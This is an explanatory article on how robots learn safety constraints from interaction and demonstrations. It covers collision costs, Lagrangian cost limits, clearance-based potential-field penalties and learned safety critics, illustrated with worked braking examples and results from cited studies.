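# How robots learn safety constraints from online interaction and from demonstrations

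## Robots, constraints and the two sources of data

A robot that moves among walls, furniture and people has to do its job without hitting them. Engineers traditionally wrote the rules for this by hand, and many still do. Researchers now also train robots to avoid collisions, and the training data can come from two sources. In online interaction, the robot tries out its current behaviour, in simulation or on hardware, and the training process penalises collisions. Demonstrations are recordings of a human or automated expert doing the task safely.

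Researchers disagree about how much to rely on interaction or demonstrations. Some think a robot should learn its constraints from interaction, because only interaction shows what follows a bad action. Others prefer demonstrations, because experts respect limits that are hard to write down. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over. A third group wants engineers to set the constraint and enforce it regardless of what the robot has learned. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996) built an early system of this kind, described in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*. It considered only speeds from which the robot could still stop, and it drove a mobile robot called RHINO at up to 95 cm/s in spaces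 with people.

### Goals and constraints

The state of a robot is everything about it and its surroundings that affects what happens next. For a wheeled robot, that means its position, heading and speed, and where the obstacles are. An action is a command to the motors. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next action. Observations rarely cover the whole state. For example, a table edge may lie outside the camera's view.

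The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) models the robot's motion as x′ = f(x, u, w), where the next state x′ depends on the current state x, the action u and noise w, such as a slipping wheel. It adds a function that scores how well the robot does its task, and a set of constraint functions c(x, u, w) that must stay at or below zero. Any of these parts may be unknown at the start. In reinforcement learning (RL), where a policy improves by trial and error, the task score is usually a reward to collect.

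Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for keeping the constraint separate from the goal, because a designer who instead subtracts points for each collision has to guess how many to subtract. If the penalty is too small, the policy learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. No formula converts the desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not restrain the robot while it is still learning. They also expect constraints to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product has little bearing on the next. Qadri and colleagues formalise this idea with a separate reward for each task and one constraint shared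 by all the tasks.

Critics of this separation point out that somebody still has to specify the constraint, and that a mistake there would make the robot unsafe, just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues reply that researchers can learn constraints from human data too, with the techniques they already use to learn rewards. This seems right, but it leaves open which data would work.

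Constraints also differ in how strictly they must be met, and Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the strictest level, the constraint holds at every step. At the next, it holds with at least a stated probability. At the weakest, training only encourages the robot to comply, for instance through a penalty or a limit on the expected total cost of a run. A robot trained under a limit on expected cost can break the constraint badly in one run and still stay within the limit on average.

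### Collisions, clearance and the point of no return

A collision is unwanted contact between the robot, or what it carries, and something else. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveys tasks that require sustained contact, such as fitting a peg into a hole, grinding a surface or massaging a person. A safety constraint for these tasks has to limit force, because a ban on contact would make them impossible.

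Clearance is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle. A policy can avoid every collision and still keep almost no clearance. If a robot passes each shelf with only a millimetre to spare, a small sensor error could cause a collision.

Clearance and collision can both be defined using the failure set, the set of states in which the constraint is already broken. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes this set with a function ℓ(x), typically the signed distance to the obstacle, which is positive outside the obstacle and negative inside it. The failure set contains every state where ℓ(x) ≤ 0. Clearance is the value of ℓ when it is positive, and a collision occurs when ℓ reaches zero.

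A robot that is outside the failure set now may still enter it a moment later. Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall at 1 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 0.25 m. If the robot is 0.2 m from the wall, it hasn't touched anything yet, but even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall about 0.28 seconds later, still moving at roughly 0.45 m/s.

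That state belongs to the unavoidable-failure set, the states from which no action can prevent failure. Control theorists call this set the backward reachable tube, and they usually define it by assuming that the robot does its best against the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Roboticists use the term inevitable collision states. *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* sets out the concept for both fixed and moving obstacles. LaValle (2020), in the textbook section *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall.

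Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at 2 m/s the robot in the example would need a metre to stop. At a standstill, the failure set and the unavoidable-failure set coincide. With brakes twice as strong, the robot could stop from its original speed in 12.5 cm, and its original position would be safe at that speed. The failure set depends only on the obstacles, but the unavoidable-failure set also depends on the robot.

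Real surroundings complicate the calculation. A robot on an open floor can swerve round a post, which makes the set smaller. The set can also grow, as in LaValle's example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors. Once the plane is inside, there may be no way to avoid a crash, so the set includes the whole cave and every state from which the plane cannot avoid entering it. LaValle adds that the usual sampling-based motion planners do not compute the set, because it is too complicated. This difficulty is one reason for using safety critics, which are learned functions that estimate how close the robot is to failure.

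In the braking example, a robot that never brakes makes its decisive mistake when it fails to brake 0.25 m from the wall, and it hits the wall a quarter of a second later. At twenty commands a second, that is a delay of five commands, so the learning algorithm has to trace the penalty for contact back to the earlier action. An engineer who knows how quickly the robot can brake can skip this step by setting a speed limit for each distance. A rule like that of Fox and colleagues would limit the robot to √(2 × 2 × 0.2), or about 0.89 m/s, at 0.2 m from the wall.

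### What each kind of data records

A demonstration records what the expert observed and did, in order, but not what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Suppose an expert drives the example robot and always begins to brake 0.5 m from the wall. The recordings show that braking at 0.5 m is acceptable, but not whether 0.3 m would also be acceptable, or that 0.2 m would be too late.

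More recordings of the same kind cannot fill this gap. Qadri and colleagues observe that a safe demonstration never passes through the unavoidable-failure set, since any run that did would end in failure. Safe recordings alone therefore cannot distinguish the wall from the strip in front of it where a crash is already certain. This limits inverse constraint learning, which is the attempt to work out what an expert was avoiding.

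Demonstrations also omit hazards that the expert never met. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, measured the effect of this omission in a simulated household where a two-armed robot handles everyday objects. An automated motion planner supplied 16,000 demonstrations, half in tidy scenes and half in scenes with six to fifteen obstacles in the robot's way. The team trained two copies of π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions), one on the 8,000 tidy demonstrations and the other on the 8,000 cluttered ones. They tested both in clutter on twelve tasks. The copy trained on tidy scenes finished 24% of its runs, and 16% of its runs without a collision. The copy trained on cluttered scenes finished 55%, and 38% without a collision.

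Among the runs that each copy finished, about two-thirds were free of collisions. The main thing the tidy demonstrations failed to teach was how to complete the task in clutter. The experiment does not isolate avoidance as a separate skill, so it does not prove that cluttered demonstrations teach it.

Online interaction records the consequences of the robot's actions. If the robot reaches 0.2 m at full speed, the log contains the crash that follows, but something still has to label it as a crash. A simulator can do this easily because it tracks where every object is. Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments released by Ray and colleagues, provides a separate cost signal at each time step, which by default is 1 if the robot has just done something forbidden and 0 otherwise. On hardware, a bumper, a force sensor or a person watching has to supply that number.

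Simple substitutes for a sensor can fail badly. Some navigation software, for example, infers contact from the robot's failure to move. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) checked this method against the simulator's collision flag, using six published policies that follow spoken-style directions through simulated houses. The method missed the contact in 78% to 88% of the episodes that contained any, because a robot scraping along a wall is still moving. A policy trained on such labels would not be penalized for most of its scrapes.

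Crashes in simulation break nothing, and Ray and colleagues credit simulators with most of RL's successes up to their time of writing. They also expected that people and other complex systems would prove too hard to simulate well, and that training would then have to move into the real world, where trial and error can hurt someone. The consequences recorded in a simulated log are also only as accurate as the simulator. In the navigation research that Pham and colleagues examined, simulated robots commonly slide along an obstacle after hitting it. When they changed the simulation so that obstacles stopped the robot, success rates fell by between 11.7 and 36.1 percentage points, with the largest drop, from 67.5% to 31.4%, for a policy called OmniNav. These tests used finished policies, but a robot trained with sliding switched on would presumably learn that brushing a wall has little consequence.

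Data on real failures is harder to get. Zhang and colleagues say that safety lags behind in vision-language-action models partly because accurate data on failed and near-miss contacts is scarce.

### How to measure safety

The most common measure is the collision rate, the share of runs with at least one collision. It depends heavily on what counts as a collision. Li and colleagues count a run if the robot shifts a bystander object by more than 1 cm, turns it by more than 0.1 radians (about 6°), or presses on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, set the limit for moving a bystander object at 5 mm but allow contact forces up to 200 newtons. Pham and colleagues count a collision when an obstacle cuts short a forward step. Because these definitions differ, collision rates should not be compared across the three benchmarks.

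A yes-or-no count also treats slight and severe violations alike. Fan and colleagues therefore add a severity score, which is 0 at the limit and rises to 1 at a fixed worse level, which for contact force is twice the limit. With a 200-newton limit, a 201-newton contact and a 500-newton impact are both violations, but the first scores 0.005 and the second scores 1.

Minimum clearance, the closest the robot came to anything during a run, captures near misses that a collision rate leaves out. It has to be read together with speed. When the example robot is 0.2 m from the wall, it cannot avoid a collision at 1 m/s, but at 0.5 m/s it can stop in about 6 cm.

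Constraint violations can be counted during training or after it. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's task performance, whether it satisfies the constraint, and its cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. A robot that hit the wall five hundred times during training and never afterwards would show no violations in the final test, but on real hardware those collisions are the main problem. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a long run can average out a bad start, and that a steady policy can have the same cost rate as one that alternates between safe and reckless behaviour. A policy that learns only from existing recordings always has a cost rate of zero because the robot does not move during training, so any violations come later. A comparison between learning from interaction and learning from demonstrations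 therefore needs to count violations both during and after training.

Most robotics papers lead with task success, which does not measure safety violations. In cluttered scenes, the best policy that Li and colleagues tested, π0.5 trained on all 16,000 demonstrations, succeeded in 61% of runs but succeeded without a collision in only 48%. Fan and colleagues found that 18% to 28% of runs were unsafe for fifteen policies with success rates above 90% on a standard set of tabletop tasks. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule, though these figures include tilted cups and slipping grasps as well as collisions. In the navigation episodes of Pham and colleagues, 38.5% to 56.8% of successes included contact when sliding was allowed. *SafeStage* (2026) reports that 71% of successful manipulation runs were unsafe, but its rules also cover more than collisions, such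 as pulling an object out from under a stack.

Policies do not always become safer as they get better at their tasks. OmniNav had the highest success rate of the six navigation policies when sliding was allowed, but also the largest share of successes with contact. On the tabletop tasks, GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA-7B, yet it was safe in 72.0% of its runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B. In the results of Li and colleagues, however, the most successful policy also had the lowest collision rate in clutter. This may be because all three of their policies learned from a planner that steered around obstacles, in scenes full of them, so a policy that copied the planner more closely would also have copied its avoidance.

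## Teaching constraints with penalties and cost limits

Supporters of online interaction want the robot to learn for itself which actions lead to a crash. The policy being trained chooses the actions, so the data changes with the policy and keeps covering its current mistakes. Suppose the robot in the braking example first brakes 0.2 m from the wall and hits it. Training makes late braking less likely, so the robot tries 0.3 m and stops before the wall, without anyone having to know or specify the stopping distance.

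Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) argue in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that a robot has to learn to avoid some hazards through interaction. For example, an engineer who wants to limit wear on a robot's parts may be unable to say in advance which states or commands to forbid. They also want the robot to respect the limit while it is still learning, which is much harder than behaving safely once trained. Interaction can be combined with demonstrations, as Waymo has done in training driving policies.

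### A fixed price for each collision

The simplest way to teach the constraint is to subtract a fixed number of points from the reward at each collision. The robot then learns to weigh collisions against other gains and losses in reward. Suppose a delivery robot loses 0.1 points for every second it takes, and a shortcut through a busy doorway saves five seconds but leads to a collision in 2% of runs. The shortcut saves 0.5 points but loses an average of 0.02 times the penalty, so the robot will take it unless the penalty exceeds 25 points. But early in training, half of the robot's attempts might end in a collision. With a penalty of 25, it would lose an average of 12.5 points per attempt to collisions, and if a delivery earns 10 points, the robot does better standing still.

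Ray and colleagues objected to this guesswork. A badly balanced reward can even teach a robot to crash. Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms in runs that ended at the first collision. When they added a large penalty for acceleration, the arm learned to collide immediately, because ending the run stopped the penalties from adding up. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, had a similar problem in preliminary tests. When collisions ended the run, a policy whose only safety penalty was for contact learned to collide every time. Hao does not trace the cause, but the task also deducted points at each step, so crashing early may again have kept the total penalty lowest.

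### A limit on expected cost

Researchers who would rather not guess a price often use a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps reward and cost apart. Write J_R(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect in a run, and J_C(π) for the total cost, counting for instance 1 for each step in contact with an obstacle. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where the designer picks the limit d. Training then has to find the price. The usual method gives each policy the score J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), in which the multiplier λ is the number of points that one unit of cost takes away. The algorithm improves the policy on this score for a while, measures the policy's cost, and then adjusts the multiplier:

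λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Training raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The floor at zero keeps training from rewarding the robot for colliding. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation".

The multiplier λ causes trouble because it depends on past costs as well as the present one. Suppose the limit is 25, η = 0.01, and the cost over three rounds of training is 45, 35 and 25. λ rises by 0.2, then by 0.1, then stops. The policy has just reached the limit, but λ is now at its highest, so training keeps pushing the cost down and the robot becomes more cautious than necessary. λ starts to fall only once the cost is below 25, and it keeps falling until the cost climbs back to 25. By then λ is at its lowest, so the cost overshoots the limit.

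Stooke and colleagues recognise this as integral control, in which a controller responds to accumulated error. For the simplified case where the cost must equal the limit, they treat training as continuous and write the motion of the policy's parameters x as

ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g(x) = 0,

where g is the excess cost, α is the multiplier's learning rate and A is a damping matrix. A weight on a spring obeys an equation of the same form. The last term pulls the policy towards the limit, and the damping, which depends on how sharply reward and cost curve, determines how quickly the swings die out. Proofs that the method eventually satisfies the limit have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the robot may go through many unsafe policies first.

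Their remedy adds two terms to the multiplier. One is proportional to the current excess, so it disappears when the excess does. The other responds to how fast the cost is changing. In a Safety Gym task with a limit of 200, this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. Later researchers disagree about how well it works elsewhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, say that it adds settings to tune and often does no better than the plain update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) offers a more complex controller that also estimates disturbances, but the evidence for it all comes from simulation.

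Better control of λ does not make information about costs arrive earlier. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Seeing Before Colliding* that simulators usually register a cost only once contact has begun, and λ rises only after the total cost has passed the limit. They trained simulated racing cars on a track with eight concrete barricades and a limit of 25 steps of contact per run. The plain multiplier method ended training with an average cost of 55.8. The version with the extra control terms reached 22.8 but earned almost no reward (0.2 points). This low reward is limited evidence against cost limits, because training without a limit earned only 1.3 points. The task reward was too sparse for any of these methods to learn much.

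Tetteh and Fleming used a pretrained vision-language model to rate the danger in each camera image and fed the average rating into the multiplier update. This early warning alone barely changed the cost, which was 40.2 with it and 40.7 without it. When they also gave less weight to images with uncertain ratings, the average cost fell to 22.5 and four of five training runs finished within the limit, but reward fell by half. A multiplier is a single number that changes between rounds of training, so it cannot indicate which moment of a run is dangerous. Learned failure prediction is better suited to that because it rates individual states and actions.

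### What an average limit permits

Suppose a delivery robot trains on a hundred equally likely floor layouts, with a limit of one collision per hundred runs. A policy that never collides in ninety-nine of the layouts but always collides in the other has an expected cost of exactly 0.01, which meets the limit. λ then stops rising, and training can end without correcting the policy's behavior in that layout. A customer whose building has that layout would get a robot that crashes on every run.

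Testing may not reveal the problem because, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, researchers can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of runs. In a hundred test runs on random layouts, the bad layout has about a 37% chance of never coming up. An average can also hide single unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

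Averages make sense for some costs. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) considers limits on a run's total suitable for quantities such as energy consumption, where low use in one hour can offset high use in another. This kind of offsetting is unacceptable for collisions. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that stays in its lane only on average.

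One response is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, called the conditional value at risk. With a yes-or-no cost, this amounts to a stricter limit on the overall average. If collisions may occur in at most half of the worst 1% of runs, the overall collision rate must be at most 0.5%, but those collisions could still all occur in one layout. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) objects more generally that such limits still average over the states where runs start, so some of those states can remain unsafe.

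Sootla and colleagues instead give each run its own budget and include the remaining balance in the policy's input. Ignoring discounting, the balance starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. Once it is negative, every further step incurs a penalty. If that penalty were infinite, an optimal policy would stay within budget with probability one, provided that any policy can. Learning algorithms cannot handle infinite penalties, so they use a large finite one, which the designer must again choose. The balance is still useful when a little cost is tolerable, because the policy can act more cautiously as the balance shrinks. If a robot must never collide, the balance stays at zero until the first collision, so it gives no warning.

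The strictest approach imposes a constraint on every state the robot passes through. Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain that a single multiplier works poorly here because it weights violations equally in every state, which makes the policy too cautious in safe states while leaving it unsafe in dangerous ones. Each state therefore needs its own multiplier. Since a robot can be in infinitely many states, researchers train a second neural network to output the multiplier λ(x) for each state x.

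The drawback is less stable training. The network generalises between neighbouring states, so a penalty learned beside a wall can spread to safe floor nearby. The network can also lose the penalty for a dangerous spot once the robot stops going there. Zhang, Yang and colleagues counter this by adding a squared penalty, which takes effect before the multiplier has adjusted, and by training the network towards a calculated target. They report higher reward and fewer violations than competing methods. But their proof of convergence assumes that the reward is concave and the violations convex in the policy, which will not generally be true when the policy is a neural network driving a robot among obstacles.

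Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, identify another problem with a common formulation in which the multiplier λ responds to the worst violation or to zero, whichever is larger. The multiplier can therefore never fall, and it keeps rising until the policy satisfies every constraint, which no policy can do if some runs begin in the unavoidable-failure set. Policy updates grow with λ, so training becomes unstable.

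Yang and colleagues' alternative for self-driving cars uses no multiplier. It sets an allowance, z, for how far the car may stray from its planned trajectory. The policy learns to minimise the larger of two numbers, the worst safety violation and the amount by which the tracking error exceeds z. A search then finds the smallest z that keeps both numbers at or below zero. They found training steadier than with multipliers, and the controller met their safety requirements in vehicle-in-the-loop tests of lane changes, overtaking and intersections.

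### Why a penalty for contact leaves no clearance

All of these methods depend on the cost the designer supplies. A cost for contact is zero at a metre from the wall and still zero at a millimetre. If the reward favours speed, the best policy leaves as little clearance as it can. In the braking example, it would brake at 0.25 m and stop with the bumper just short of the wall. Suppose the trained robot brakes slightly earlier, at 0.26 m. If its brakes later wear and deliver 1.8 m/s² instead of 2, it hits the wall at about 0.25 m/s. Raising λ during training would not have prevented this, because λ multiplies the contact cost, which was already zero.

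A designer can instead start charging some distance from the obstacle. Hao used a margin of 80 mm, within which each step costs

1.5 × ((80 − clearance)/80)² points.

The penalty is zero at 80 mm from the obstacle, 0.375 at 40 mm and 1.5 at the surface. Engineers have steered robot arms with similar formulas since the 1980s and call them artificial potential fields, because the obstacle acts like an electric charge that repels the arm.

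To test the idea, Hao simulated a Franka Panda, a seven-joint arm that had to reach goals beyond two pillars. The policy received the position and speed of the arm's tip and the location of the goal, but no information about the pillars. Apart from a random drift of up to 15 mm, the pillars stood in the same place in every run, so the policy could learn the layout from the penalties. For each version of the reward, Hao used pillars 30 mm in radius to train 30 copies of the policy from different random seeds. Each copy then attempted 50 goals at each of six pillar sizes, up to a radius of 55 mm.

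When the pillars were the same size as in training, copies trained with the field never collided, and those trained without it collided in 6.5% of runs. The gap was much wider with larger pillars. Without the field, the collision rate was 30.1% at a radius of 35 mm and 90.4% at 55 mm. With the field, collisions first appeared at 50 mm, in 0.9% of runs, and reached 5.3% at 55 mm.

The policy received no information about the pillars, so it followed the same path whatever their size, and adding 25 mm to their radius reduced the clearance by exactly 25 mm. Copies trained with the field had kept an average clearance of 47.9 mm, which left them 22.9 mm. Copies trained without it had kept only 9.6 mm, less than the added radius.

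The field also raises the penalty for contact from 0.2 to 1.7 points per step, so perhaps a higher penalty alone would have been enough. Hao retrained the policy without the field at penalties of 5 and 10. In the table, safe success means reaching the goal without touching a pillar.

| Reward | Copies trained | Clearance at 30 mm radius | Safe success at 30 mm | At 40 mm | At 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
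| Contact penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Contact penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Contact penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Contact penalty 0.2 plus field | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Increasing the penalty fiftyfold added less than 8 mm of clearance, and the benefit varied widely between copies. When Hao added the pillars' positions and surfaces to the observations, policies without the field still collided in 13.5% of runs at the training size and 83.1% at the largest size.

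The field increased clearance but made paths about 19% longer, and at the training size 5.7% of runs with the field ended without reaching the goal. In the final check during training, copies with the field reached 93.5% of goals, compared with 99.0% for copies without it. Most of the missed goals lay at the far edge of the work area, and Hao could not establish why. Doubling the field's strength widened the clearance to 68 mm, but three of ten copies never learned to reach the goal. Under two other learning algorithms, two copies in twenty also never learned to reach it, even at normal strength.

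The simulation probably contributed to the size of the effect. The pillars had no solid body, so the arm could pass through one, receive a small penalty and still reach the goal. Only collisions with the tip of the arm counted. Hao did not vary the pillar size during training, which might have taught the policy to keep further away. The study also did not compare the field with cost limits or with the barrier functions that engineers use to correct unsafe commands. A cost limit could include clearance if the cost counted time spent inside the margin, but Hao did not test this.

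A conventional planner that used the same kind of field and was given the pillars' positions had no collisions at any size. It reached 90% of the goals, but its paths were more than twice as long as the learned policy's.

### Collision rates in current systems

Weihing and Eivazi's reach-avoid benchmark, from July 2026, tests a clearance penalty entirely in simulation. A sphere of 10 cm radius appears at random anywhere in the arm's workspace, and the policy receives its position. Each link incurs a penalty that grows steadily once the link comes within a set distance of the sphere. The best policy for the Franka arm reached the target in 95.2% of runs and hit the sphere in 2.5%. The UR5e, an industrial arm whose wrist can strike its own forearm, reached the target in 86.8%, hit the sphere in 4.8% and hit itself in 2.7%.

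Giving the policy each link's distance from the sphere was the most useful single change, cutting obstacle collisions from 8% to 4.5%. Policies still adapted to the obstacle size they trained on, though much less than in Hao's experiment. Those trained with a sphere of 2.5 cm radius hit a 10 cm sphere in 6.6% of runs, compared with 4.1% for policies trained at 10 cm. Training with a 30 cm sphere lowered the rate to 3.3%, but those policies reached fewer targets.

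*Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses cost limits instead. Its policy earns reward for following the commanded position smoothly and has a separate limit for each of four costs: collisions of the arm's body, intrusions by the tool, excessive tip speed and excessive joint speed. The tool cost applies as soon as a corner of a box around the tool comes within 25 mm of an obstacle, so the constraint includes some clearance. An operator can switch this cost off when the tool has to touch something. A safety critic gives the policy direct control of the arm when a collision looks likely.

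Across 20,000 simulated ten-second runs with the tool constraint on, the arm's body collided in 0.42% and the tool violated its constraint in 1.31%. The arm succeeded in only 67.3% of the runs, so most failures involved no contact. When the tool was allowed to touch things, success rose to 82.5% and body collisions to 0.82%. These rates also depended on training the system's perception first. When Lee and colleagues instead trained the whole system from scratch with the same constrained algorithm, it succeeded in about 10% of runs and collided several times as often.

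In 50 simulated trials at each speed, the system never hit a stationary obstacle, but it hit one moving at 0.2 m/s in 6% of trials and one moving at 0.4 m/s in 36%. A hand-written potential-field controller hit the moving obstacles about as often when it had to estimate distances from sensor data (8% and 38%) and less often when it knew the obstacle's true position and shape (2% and 18%). On the real arm, Lee and colleagues measured positioning accuracy and demonstrated avoidance of a fixed obstacle, but they did not report a collision rate.

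Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, counted collisions on hardware. Their policies observe the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, and some also earn a reward for moving in the direction given by a potential field. In 100 simulated tests among ten spheres, this reward raised collision-free success from 62% to 75% for policies that sensed distance only at the arm's tip, and from 56% to 78% for those that sensed it along the arm.

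The team then ran each policy ten times on a real arm with two fixed obstacles, without further training. The policies without guidance reached the goal cleanly in 13 of 20 trials, and those with guidance in 11 of 20. There were too few trials to conclude that guidance hurts, but the advantage it had in simulation did not appear. Ikeshima and colleagues attribute some of the collisions to their single camera, which could not see behind the obstacles.

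## Safety critics that predict failure

A safety critic estimates how likely or how close failure is if the robot takes a proposed action. The robot can then reject that action without changing the rest of its behaviour. Critics learn from recorded failures, so nobody has to specify the dangerous states in advance.

### The case for learning what is dangerous

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) argue that robots should learn safety constraints, just as learning has replaced hand-written rules in many other applications. Rules written for one robot or building tend not to carry over to the next, and Srinivasan and colleagues expect the same of safety rules. A simple detector can report that a walking robot has fallen or that a robot hand has dropped a cube, but it is much harder to list every combination of joint angles, speeds and grips that leads to the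 fall or the drop. Their method therefore asks people only for the detector and uses training to learn which situations lead to failure.

A safety critic needs data from unsafe states to learn to predict failure. The robot can collect this data where failure does little harm, for example in simulation, at low speed or with a person standing by, or the data can come from records of past accidents. The robot then uses the trained critic on a more dangerous task. This works only if the critic's estimates are still accurate there, and much of the later research deals with cases where they aren't.

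The argument is weak for the robot in the braking example, because an engineer can calculate its stopping distance with a one-line formula. It is stronger for objects that slip, tip or deform, because nobody has a good model of how they move.

### Estimating the chance of failure

Let c be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a run ends as soon as the robot fails. Q(s, a) is the probability that the robot fails after taking action a in state s and then following its policy, except that a failure k steps away counts for only γ^k, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If the robot has already failed, Q is 1. If it hasn't, any failure still to come is one step nearer when counted from the next state, so Q is γ times the average value there. Together, the two cases give

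Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and E averages over everything that might happen. With γ = 1, Q is simply the probability that the run ever ends in failure.

To train the critic, the algorithm takes a recorded step, calculates the right-hand side from the critic's current estimates, and adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to the result. At first, only the failures have the right value. Further training corrects the estimates for states one step before a failure, then two steps before, and so on, which is how the critic learns to link a crash to the earlier action that caused it.

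Suppose the robot in the braking example receives ten commands a second and its policy holds a constant 1 m/s, so each step covers 0.1 m. When the robot is k steps from impact, Q = γ^k. An alarm sounds when Q is above 0.3. With γ = 0.8, Q is 0.26 at six steps and 0.33 at five, so the alarm sounds at 0.5 m. The robot needs 0.25 m to stop, so it can still avoid the crash. With γ = 0.5, Q is still 0.25 at two steps, so the alarm doesn't sound until 0.1 m, when a crash is already certain.

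A discount very close to 1 causes the opposite problem. With γ = 0.99, the alarm would sound 11.9 m from the wall, so in most rooms it would sound everywhere. When Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) mapped their critics in *Recovery RL*, they found that raising γ spread the predicted risk around each obstacle until safe and unsafe places were hard to tell apart. They tuned γ and the threshold separately for each task, and one of their navigation tasks uses the example's values of 0.8 and 0.3. Across their six simulated tasks, the chosen settings give two to eight steps' warning of a certain collision.

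The discount fixes the warning time, which is half a second in the example, but stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 2 m/s the alarm would sound at 1 m, exactly the distance the robot needs to stop. At 3 m/s it would sound at 1.5 m, but the robot would need 2.25 m. The designer therefore has to choose the settings for the fastest speed and accept early alarms at lower speeds.

Q also depends on what the robot does next. At the same spot, Q is zero under a policy that always brakes in time and 0.33 under one that never brakes.

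### Masking risky actions

SQRL, a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, uses the critic as a mask. The policy proposes several actions, the mask removes those with a Q above the threshold, and the robot picks from the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If none remain, it takes the least risky action. During pre-training, the robot favours actions just below the threshold because their outcomes show most clearly where the boundary lies. When the robot moves to the new task, a multiplier also makes the policy less likely to propose actions that the mask would remove.

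The SQRL experiments used three simulated settings, each with an easier task for pre-training and a harder one afterwards. A four-legged robot learned to run at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. While learning the faster gait, it fell in about 5% of runs with the critic and about three times as often without it. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two pits of lava, the failure rate during learning was 1%. A robot hand that had to turn a cube dropped it least often with SQRL, but an unconstrained policy became better at turning it because the mask had made the hand too cautious.

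The threshold controls how much risk the robot accepts. In the lava task, with random noise added to its movements, the robot took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the robot tries on the new task stays within the threshold, provided that four assumptions hold:

- The critic is exact for every state and action it has seen.
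- Any action that can lead straight to failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The pre-training data cover every state and action that comes up in the new task.
- Every state that is not yet a failure offers an action that leads to another such state.

They do not claim that their experiments meet these assumptions. The last assumption excludes the braking robot, because at 5 cm from the wall and 1 m/s it has not failed yet but will hit the wall within one step whatever it does. In effect, the proof covers only robots that can still avoid failure from every state in which they have not already failed.

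### Handing over to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues train two policies. The task policy learns only to collect reward, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce the risk that the critic estimates. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If the critic's risk estimate for that action is above the threshold, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action instead. They argue that a single policy trained for both reward and safety has to compromise between the two, which can make it worse at the task.

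When the recovery policy takes over from the task policy, the algorithm records the result under the action that the task policy proposed. Suppose the task policy proposes driving at the wall, and the recovery policy backs the robot away. The task policy then learns that proposing to drive at the wall gets it no closer to the goal. If the algorithm recorded the result under the backing-away action instead, the task policy would get no feedback on its proposal and might keep making it.

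Before the robot started its task, the researchers trained the critic and the recovery policy on violations they had staged. For navigation, they placed the robot at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For tasks with blocks, they guided the gripper towards the target and added random noise to its movements near the target, so that blocks were likely to topple. The recordings don't have to show the task itself, so data from other tasks in the same surroundings would also work.

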